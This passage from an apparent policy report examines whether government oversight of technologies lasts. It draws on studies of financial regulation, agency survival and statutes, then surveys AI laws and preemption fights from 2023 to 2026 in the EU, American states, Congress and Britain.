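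The erosion view gets less support, because once oversight began, it did not disappear for as long as a decade in any of the four cases. It came closest to disappearing in surveillance after 2001, but even then the secret court restricted the NSA's use of phone records in 2009, after learning that the agency had described its practices inaccurately. The long periods without effective control came earlier, before 1906 for medicines and before the mid-1970s for surveillance. If AI follows the same pattern, oversight is more likely to arrive late than to disappear once it has begun.

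### How far to trust famous cases

Historians write about these technologies because something went badly wrong. Suppose 80 of every 100 new technologies come under dull, accepted rules and 20 go through public disasters. Someone who picks four from the 20 will conclude that oversight is always a struggle. Passenger lifts and household wiring can kill people, but few voters could name the rules that govern them. Choosing famous cases therefore makes settled oversight look rarer than it is. Unnoticed harms create the opposite bias, because they leave no history to study.

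The four main cases all come from the United States, which stayed a democracy throughout, so they cannot show what happens to technical oversight when democratic government fails. It is also hard to say what each law achieved. Aircraft became safer partly because of better engines and radar, which would have arrived under weaker regulation too, and we cannot observe how safe American aviation would have been without the FAA. Judgments about recent changes are the least certain. The NRC's new rules, for example, may turn out over the next twenty years to be a sensible correction or the start of a disaster.

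Whichever earlier technologies are chosen for comparison, AI also differs from them in that companies and regulators can both use it to do their own work. A medicine could not write its maker's application or help an official find the flaw in it. AI can also change after approval, whereas a medicine's chemistry stayed the same. Software that checked designs reliably might have let the FAA's 45 people supervise Boeing's 1,500 properly. But if the company has the better software, or the regulator has to rent its software from the company it is inspecting, the gap between them could grow faster than it ever did in aviation.

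## What long-run data show about financial rules, agencies and laws

Medicines, aviation, nuclear energy and surveillance are a small sample. Economists and political scientists have compiled larger ones, covering financial crises since 1720, hundreds of government agencies and more than 800 state policies. Much of this research is about whether a rule or an agency still exists, which is easier to establish than whether it constrains anyone.

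### Ten financial booms

Finance has the longest record of governments trying to control a rich and technical industry. Jihad Dagher, an economist who later helped build the formal model of regulatory cycles, studied that record in a paper for the International Monetary Fund. Dagher (2018) compared ten booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the 2008 crises in the United States and Europe. Nine came from Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's well-known list of the biggest bubbles. Dagher included crises that followed a surge in private lending or share prices and left out government debt crises.

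For each case, he used existing histories to judge whether the government was loosening or tightening its control of finance before and after the crash. He counted enforcement and supervision as well as legislation, so a government could loosen control without changing the law.

The pattern was nearly uniform. Governments relaxed control during the booms and often fuelled them with subsidised credit. The crashes nearly always led to a change of government. The new governments had usually promised to be tougher on bankers, and they rewrote the rules and set up new agencies. Some of those rules did not survive the next boom. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether strong institutions that are less open to private interests can make the cycle milder.

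His first example shows how long a cycle can take. The Bubble Act of 1720 banned joint-stock companies that lacked Parliament's approval. Parliament repealed it about a century later, in 1825, under heavy lobbying at the height of the next bubble. That bubble burst within months, and another round of reform followed. The start of the example fits the cycle a little awkwardly, because Parliament passed the Act in June 1720, while share prices were still rising.

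The study selected ten booms that ended in a crash, so it cannot show how often governments loosen financial rules without serious harm, or how often a boom ends without a crash under steady rules. Dagher also judged the cases himself from other people's histories, and a historian who knows that a crash is coming tends to notice the warnings that officials ignored. He takes no position on whether the looser or the tighter rules were better. Still, even allowing for some hindsight, a pattern this regular across three centuries and several countries is hard to dismiss.

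### A cycle or a ratchet

John Coffee of Columbia University has called the pattern a "regulatory sine curve". His explanation starts from Olson's point about which groups organise most easily. Banks lobby all the time. Investors and taxpayers become a political force only after a crash, when they are angry enough for ambitious politicians to take up their cause, and they lose interest once markets recover.

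The retreat can be fast or slow. According to Coffee, much of the legislation of the 1930s held for decades, while the retreat from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 crisis, began almost at once. He saw a slower reversal in Europe. One difference between the two American reforms is how much Congress decided itself. In 1933 it separated commercial and investment banking through the Glass-Steagall Act, and parts of that separation lasted until 1999. Dodd-Frank left hundreds of decisions to agencies, so lobbyists could start trying to influence the details as soon as the president signed it.

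Roberta Romano of Yale Law School looks at the same American laws and sees a regulatory ratchet. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes it in four steps:

1. Congress passes major financial laws only after a crisis, when nobody yet knows much about what happened.
2. Legislators are in a hurry, so they take proposals off the shelf that may not fit the problem.
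3. The resulting law has flaws, because financial markets are uncertain and keep changing.
4. American checks and balances make the law hard to revise or repeal, so the flaws stay and the next crisis adds another layer.

Some of Romano's evidence from Dodd-Frank concerns delay. Four years after the Act, agencies had missed 45 per cent of its 280 rulemaking deadlines. They had finished 52 per cent of the 398 rules it required and had not yet proposed 24 per cent. Romano blames the complexity of the task and intense lobbying by the companies affected.

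One of her examples fits Coffee's account at least as well as her own. The Act made firms that bundle mortgages into securities keep 5 per cent of the risk, unless the mortgages were safe enough to be exempt. In 2011 regulators proposed that, to count as safe, a mortgage would need a 20 per cent down payment, among other things. Legislators, the housing industry and consumer groups all objected, and the final rule of 2014 required no down payment. The duty survived but applied to far fewer loans. Romano thought the duty was misguided anyway, because banks that kept mortgage risk had been among the casualties of 2008. The public may therefore have lost little.

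Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Romano's ratchet concerns how many rules accumulate, while Dagher and Coffee are interested in how hard regulation bites. A crude way to separate the two is

effective constraint = number of duties × share of breaches that regulators act on

If the rulebook contains 100 duties and regulators act on 30 per cent of breaches, the score is 30. If Congress adds 50 duties after a scandal and regulators later act on only 10 per cent of breaches, the score falls to 15, meaning the constraint has halved even though the rulebook has grown by half.

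American bank regulation since 2010 has moved in roughly this way.

| Year | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Tighter |
| 2013 | Final rule against banks trading on their own account | Tighter |
| 2018 | Congress raises the size at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets | Looser |
| 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank fails, and regulators propose higher capital requirements that they never adopt in that form | Tightening fails |
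| 2025 | Congress nearly halves the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created | Looser |
| 2026 | Lower leverage requirements for the largest banks take effect | Looser |

Dagher wrote in January 2018 that the United States was probably about to enter a period of deregulation, and the change in supervision came four months later. Silicon Valley Bank was well above the old threshold and below the new one when it failed. Romano can fairly point out that Dodd-Frank is still law after sixteen years and that Congress has only trimmed it. But measuring strictness by the Act's survival would miss most of what happened after 2018.

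Romano's remedy is to give crisis laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to review them once it knows more. She expects lobbying to become less intense if companies know they will get a second hearing. On Coffee's account, this is dangerous because the industry would still be paying attention at the time of the review, after voters had stopped. This is a good objection for rules that protect a scattered public, but it is weaker where the rule's supporters are organised too, or where the rule legally continues unless Congress votes to end it.

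### How many agencies die

Financial rules are hard to score for strictness, but political scientists have been able to count agencies, which have founding dates and sometimes closing dates. Herbert Kaufman was the first to do so, in a 1976 book about whether government organisations are immortal. He compared the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that most of the 1923 agencies still existed.

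A quarter of a century later, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, called the immortality of government agencies a myth. He listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. His paper gives this as 62 per cent, and later writers often repeat that figure, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, removed temporary bodies and others that did not belong on the list, which left 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57 per cent. All three figures are about six in ten.

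Kaufman's result also appears in two versions. Lewis reports 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which would be 6 per cent. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, gives 15 per cent. Both percentages are based on the same 27 deaths, but the higher one counts only the roughly 175 agencies that existed in 1923. The total of 421 also includes agencies founded after 1923 and still alive in 1973, which by definition could not have died.

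*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) tracks 723 British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Because the studies cover periods of different lengths, they are best compared by average risk per year.

| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | Share | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | About 175 in US departments, 1923 to 1973 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
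| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946 to 1997 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from the same list, corrected | 227 | 57% | 3.6% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British bodies, 1985 to 2008 | 420 | 58% | 7.4% |

The apparent tenfold rise in the closure rate of American agencies after the Second World War comes from how Kaufman counted closures. He compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one founded in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

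Much of the remaining difference comes from how Kaufman and Lewis defined an agency's death. According to Kuipers and colleagues, Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies that had changed their name, location and functions, even if the staff and some of the work carried on elsewhere. Under Lewis's definition, two cases from 1995 count equally as terminations. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board, and it closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of what the bureau did.

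The Atomic Energy Commission also counts as terminated under that rule, because Congress abolished it in 1974, although reactor safety got a more independent regulator as a result. The six-in-ten figure therefore measures how often governments replace organisations. It is very little guide to how often they stop overseeing something, and Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the authority to do it.

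### Hostile successors and awkward ages

Lewis's finding about political turnover is more useful for the future of AI oversight than his total. An agency's risk of being abolished was about 67 per cent higher in any year when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since the agency's supporters then had no branch of government from which to defend it. The risk rose most, by 236 per cent in Lewis's estimate, when one party had created the agency while in full control and the other party now had full control. A new majority in the House made little difference by itself.

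An agency with an ordinary 2 per cent risk of ending each year has a 4 per cent chance of ending within two years. Two years under a completely hostile government would raise that to 13 per cent, so most agencies would still survive. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those that presidents or departments set up on their own authority. A government that wants its AI agency to outlast it should therefore create the agency by statute.

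An agency's age matters as well. Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, had also argued that agencies are most at risk when they are new and grow safer as they make allies. Carpenter and Lewis thought the risk should rise before it falls. They reasoned that politicians mostly hear about an agency when something goes wrong, which seldom happens. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so politicians wait until they have heard a lot of bad news about it. A new agency has not had time to fail badly, and one that has lasted for decades has usually given its overseers few reasons to act.

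The American data support this. The risk of closure started low, peaked when agencies were about five years old, and then declined unevenly. The timing of the peak is uncertain, and in the most flexible version of the analysis it could just as well be the second year. Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the government was running a large deficit. Shutting an agency costs money before it saves any.

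An AI regulator founded in 2026 would reach the dangerous age in about 2031, under a different president and possibly after its first public failure. Older regulators that take on AI as an extra duty have already passed that age. This favors giving the work to existing agencies, at least where they understand the technology, though the new duty can disappear even if the agency survives.

### Britain, where turnover seemed not to matter

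Greasley and Hanretty found that turnover had an effect close to zero in Britain, where public bodies were no more likely to end under a government far from their founders' politics than under one close to them. They had expected a large effect. Turnover should matter more in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can abolish almost anything, and there is no separately elected president to stop it.

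A body's purpose mattered more. Regulators' yearly risk of being abolished was about half that of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty think governments hesitate to abolish a regulator because investors and the public would see it as a broken promise. The risk for bodies set up to give expert advice or to keep politicians out of decisions such as arts grants was in between, and not clearly different from that of regulators.

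The missing effect of turnover has several possible explanations. Parties that expect to lose power one day may leave each other's agencies alone. British governments may build fewer political preferences into their agencies than American ones do. A less comforting possibility is that agencies survive by giving up some of their independence, adjusting to each new government well enough that it has no reason to close them.

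The test was limited because Britain changed its governing party only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997. Greasley and Hanretty also tracked policy shifts within each party's time in office, but those are a weak substitute for a change of power. After the next change, in 2010, the new coalition announced a mass abolition of public bodies. It considered closing the Food Standards Agency, then kept it but moved food labelling and authenticity checks to ministries, a loss that a table of surviving and abolished agencies would not show. When horse meat turned up in ready meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to that reform.

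### Laws, repeals and close votes

Statutes are more durable than agencies, though Congress keeps altering them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant American laws were more likely to be amended by later Congresses if they came from a divided government or from a House and Senate that disagreed strongly. This was true even though both parties have a stake in a compromise. A strong and united coalition can apparently write a law that is harder to undo. The study counts amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, so an amended law has not necessarily declined.

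Outright repeal is much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched for every major repeal by Congress from 1877 to 2012 and found 89, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They relied on newspapers and reference works, so their count misses any repeals that went unreported. Calculating the risk of repeal per law would also require knowing how many major laws were in force.

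Repeals came in bursts, mainly when a united party took control after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who won both chambers in 1994, for example, had waited decades to do so, as Ragusa notes in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*. In his model, a typical increase in unity (one standard deviation) is associated with a 208 per cent higher probability of repeal for a party in that position. For a party that had already controlled both chambers for ten years, more unity made no difference. Tax laws and wartime laws were the easiest to repeal.

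Some campaigns for repeal go on for decades and fail. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major domestic repeal campaigns since 1900. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded in 1933, and the one against the Affordable Care Act of 2010 failed in Congress in 2017. The third targets a clause of a 1947 labour law that lets states forbid contracts requiring workers to pay union fees. Democratic Party platforms called for repeal of the law or the clause nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the clause remains, and 26 states were using it in 2023.

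In this last case, the scope of a federal law has been disputed for almost eighty years while the law has continued to operate, which makes it a very good example of the persistence view. Federalism helped prolong the dispute, because opponents who lost in Washington could keep fighting state by state. Mayhew and Yan suggest that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft" on such questions.

None of these studies shows what would have happened if the law had never passed. A durable law may simply be a popular one that would have passed a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, with votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A policy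 that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.5, so any later difference between the policies that passed and those that failed is probably due to the result itself.

A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. The gap was already more than 40 percentage points after twenty years. Many of the rejected policies passed later, mostly in the first few decades, and after that very little changed in either group.

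The best-fitting explanation Freitas-Groff found for why policies last is that people stop thinking about the subject once the vote is over. There was no sign that policies last because voters grow to like them. Policies that got the most news coverage before the election, or that directly affected the most people, were less persistent. Failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so the gap may be smaller where legislators can bargain over the details.

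AI is likely to stay in the news, so a prominent AI law would probably be less persistent than most. Provisions that attract little attention are more likely to last. The US government's inventories of its own AI uses have outlasted the more visible right to opt out, which is consistent with this but is only one case. The result also applies to laws that fail to pass. If a legislature narrowly rejects an AI law, decades could go by without one, even if the public would support the law when asked.

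### Alive on paper

Public inattention protects the text of a law, because nobody tries to reopen it, but weakens enforcement, because nobody complains when inspections stop. Freitas-Groff measured the first effect and Coffee described the second. Together, the two effects would produce many old rules that regulators apply less and less, until a disaster reminds people that the rules exist.

Survival data cannot show whether an agency that still exists in law can do its work. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave such an agency "effectively dead". They excluded these cases, arguing that they are rare, that cuts often come shortly before a real closure, and that cuts and closures probably follow similar patterns. That was reasonable for a study of the years up to 1997, but it would be harder to defend now, because three weakened agencies would all count as survivors. In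 February 2025, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop most work, months before Congress cut the bureau's funding limit. The federal privacy board lost its quorum, and the Food and Drug Administration lost much of its staff.

Kuipers and colleagues add a reason not to treat survival as a sign of quality. In their study of 142 independent US agencies, those that rethought their basic goals did not last significantly longer or shorter than the rest, although much management theory predicts that they should last longer. An old agency may therefore be good at its job, or it may just never have attracted a determined opponent.

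Better measures would include the number of qualified staff, inspections, and cases in which an agency forced a company to change something. These can be misread too. A fall in penalties can mean that inspectors have given up or that companies have started to obey, and distinguishing the two requires separate information about the harm itself. Gordon and Hafer's study of mine safety worked because there were records of both enforcement and accidents, but neither kind of record exists yet for most uses of AI.

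### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until 2026, Congress allowed the president to dismiss the leaders of many American regulators only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. This protection was supposed to keep the regulators working under a hostile president. The Supreme Court approved it in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

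*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that an agency uses this power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. It concluded that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run such an agency. Justice Sotomayor's dissent replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887.

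The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, accepting that Congress may protect its governors from dismissal and citing the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court also found the administration had not let the governor it tried to dismiss argue her case. The Court did not decide how its ruling applies to specialised courts or to officials below the top level.

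The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but in practice the president can probably now dismiss the leaders of dozens of similar commissions at will. These include the commissions that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products, where Trump had also dismissed Democratic members, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Several of these commissions would be natural overseers of AI in hiring or consumer goods. The privacy board's position is less clear because it cannot issue binding rules.

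All the American agencies in Lewis's data existed under the old rule. His later work found that some agencies with insulation from presidential control lasted longer than others, but this may no longer hold where the insulation was protection from dismissal. That does not necessarily mean more agencies will close. Abolishing an agency takes time, money and often an act of Congress, and a president who can quickly replace its leaders has less need to do it. Closures could well fall while White House control increases, as may have happened with the British bodies that survived by adjusting to each government.

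The older estimates therefore probably understate how much a change of president can now alter oversight. FTC commissioners used to serve overlapping seven-year terms, so a new president inherited some opponents and had to wait for them to leave, which slowed changes in both directions. A president can now loosen oversight of AI companies sooner, and a successor can tighten it sooner, provided that enough experienced staff remain to carry out the new policy. Oversight would then swing further with each election, but it could still persist as long as the low points are neither too deep nor too long.

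Congress could slow the swings again. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could take back some of the powers it gave these agencies, though Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a law. Congress could also require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. Each of these changes would make it harder for one party to misuse an agency, but would also make it easier to block the agency from acting, which would usually suit a company under investigation.

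## AI oversight in practice, 2023 to 2026

AI-specific laws have a much shorter history than bank rules or drug laws. Hardly any democracy had such a law before 2023, and several of those passed since then have not taken effect. But the period includes a change of American president, and some governments have already reversed their own AI measures.

In the table, an extension adds a duty or applies an existing law to AI. A delay postpones a duty or blocks a bill that may return in another form. A reversal removes an enacted duty or leaves it with little effect. An open dispute is a step that doesn't yet change anyone's duties but concerns who may impose them.

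| Date | Place | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy | Privacy regulator forces ChatGPT offline until OpenAI makes changes | Extension |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden orders developers to report their largest training runs | Extension |
| May 2024 | Colorado | Governor signs a law against discrimination by AI | Extension |
| August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force, with duties phased in over several years | Extension |
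| September 2024 | California | Governor vetoes SB 1047 | Delay |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Reversal |
| July 2025 | US | Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Open dispute |
| August 2025 | EU | Duties begin for general-purpose models | Extension |
| August 2025 | Colorado | Legislature postpones the 2024 law | Delay |
| September 2025 | California | Governor signs SB 53 | Extension |
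| December 2025 | US | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | Open dispute |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor signs the RAISE Act | Extension |
| May 2026 | Colorado | A weaker law replaces the 2024 one | Reversal |
| June 2026 | US | Draft of the Great American AI Act proposes three years of preemption | Open dispute |
| July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus postpones duties for high-risk AI | Delay |
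| July 2026 | EU | The same amendment bans "nudification" apps from December | Extension |
| July 2026 | Illinois | Governor signs SB 315 | Extension |
| November 2026 | US | Democrats win Congress, and a sponsor of the main federal bill offers to spare stronger state laws | Open dispute |
| November 2026 | Britain | Prime minister puts international principles ahead of a British AI bill | Delay |

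Nine of the nineteen steps are extensions. The two reversals cancelled two of those nine, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

### Europe postpones its main duties

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The first bans took effect in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

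Most of the duties that would protect an ordinary job applicant or borrower are in the EU AI Act's high-risk part, which was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even the earlier of these dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

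A postponement leaves the duty in the law, and there are good reasons to delay enforcing a rule until people know how to comply with it. But companies that dislike the duties now know that a deadline can be postponed in its last week. If the December 2027 deadline holds, the Omnibus will look like a correction to an overambitious timetable.

The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban had begun to apply in December. The ban followed an outcry early in the year over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The EU acted about as quickly as the United States did in its fastest responses to the drug disasters of 1937 and 1962, and for similar reasons. Victims could see what had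 happened to them, and few politicians wanted to defend the product.

The clearest case of European law being enforced against a leading developer predates the AI Act. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding age checks, fuller privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority did not need an AI statute because a general privacy law adopted in 2016 already gave it the power to stop the processing, and it was willing to use that power.

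### American states legislate while Washington retreats

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so on his first day back in office. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that California, New York and Illinois later used the same computing threshold.

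In June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier AI models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal government was now asking for some of the information it had given up the right to demand about sixteen months earlier.

California needed two attempts to pass a safety law for large AI models. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not they were used for risky purposes. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the audit and shutdown requirements but requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework,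 report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 then added a requirement California had dropped, that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the bill drew almost unanimous support, including from Republicans.

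Colorado moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department then sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). However, ABC News found no sign in mid-June that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law, so the department's exact role is unclear. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

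The law's opponents got much of what they wanted without having to prove that anything was wrong with it. Legislators might have narrowed the law even without the lawsuits, because Polis had doubts about the original version when he signed it and had asked them to revise it before it took effect.

In other states, the pressure came earlier and left less of a record. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists direct political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah among the administration's tactics. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's lower house, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and can try again from the Senate.

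### Who may write the rules

Federal preemption of state AI laws would settle much of this at once, and its supporters have pursued it through Congress and by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another bill to attach preemption to. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

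The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that federal law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Two days earlier, the Supreme Court had confirmed that the president could dismiss the commission's members at will. EPIC replied to the commission that it has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its law by then.

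A president can threaten a state through an executive order but cannot repeal its statutes that way, so the serious contest is in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarizes the 269-page draft, which would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire government-licensed auditors twice a year. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The developers' duties and the limits on states would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours.

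Under the draft bill, states would have given up laws they had already enacted in exchange for federal duties that did not yet exist. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that Congress should not pass the bill as drafted, but that a similar one with narrower preemption would be "an excellent first step". FPF points out that the line between development and use could be hard to apply. If a state requires chatbots to treat children more carefully, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulates development or use.

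The sponsors came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state laws only on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, a power that no American AI law has so far contained. The suspension could last 45 days, or a renewable 90 days after a formal finding. A company that ignored the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

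Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thought this an improvement. But its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to build. It also noted that the July bill had dropped the June draft's expiry date for preemption. The states would therefore have needed another act of Congress to regain powers that the June draft would have returned by default. This matters a good deal if Congress repeals major laws as rarely as the historical counts suggest.

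The bill did not advance. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### What the November elections changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI industry groups and AI safety groups both spent money on the campaign, but AI was not the main reason for the result. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

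Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, emphasizes that most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and that the president can still veto them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the election, when it looked as if Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto, so the forecast depends heavily on Trump agreeing to sign.

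Congressional committees can act without the president. The new majority will choose what Congress investigates, and its chairs can issue subpoenas to companies and agencies, as Bracy (2026) explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. The election therefore strengthens two parts of Congress's oversight, getting information and demanding reasons, but leaves its power to impose new duties about the same. Democrats also gained governorships, attorney general's offices and state legislative chambers, which may revive stalled bills. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's original AI law, won a seat in the US House.

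The clearest effect so far is on preemption. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The full text was not yet public (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The industry had wanted a federal ceiling on state rules, and a floor might leave companies with much the same variety of state laws as before. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise expects differing state laws to survive the midterms, possibly alongside a federal standard.

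### Britain waits for an agreement

Britain has no general AI statute. In 2023 a Conservative government left the oversight of AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but did not introduce it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models only with the developers' consent, because it has no statutory right of access.

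Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Under the plan set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

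This order has some merit, since a company can move its work out of a strict country. But agreements among the G20 are not legally binding, and several members are not democracies. The ozone treaty followed a different model, in which the United States had restricted CFCs on its own nine years earlier. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to report incidents without waiting for China or the United States, and this would give the compact at least one working example.

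### Incident reporting, from veto to law

Almost all of these laws and bills include a duty to report serious accidents, which makes that duty a good one to examine closely. Whether anyone will ever file a report depends on the details of the duty, even though it sounds technical and uncontroversial.

SB 1047 would have required developers to tell California's attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. That included near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a serious failure of the controls on it. After the bill was vetoed, legislators put a new version of this duty in SB 53, and it has applied since January 2026.

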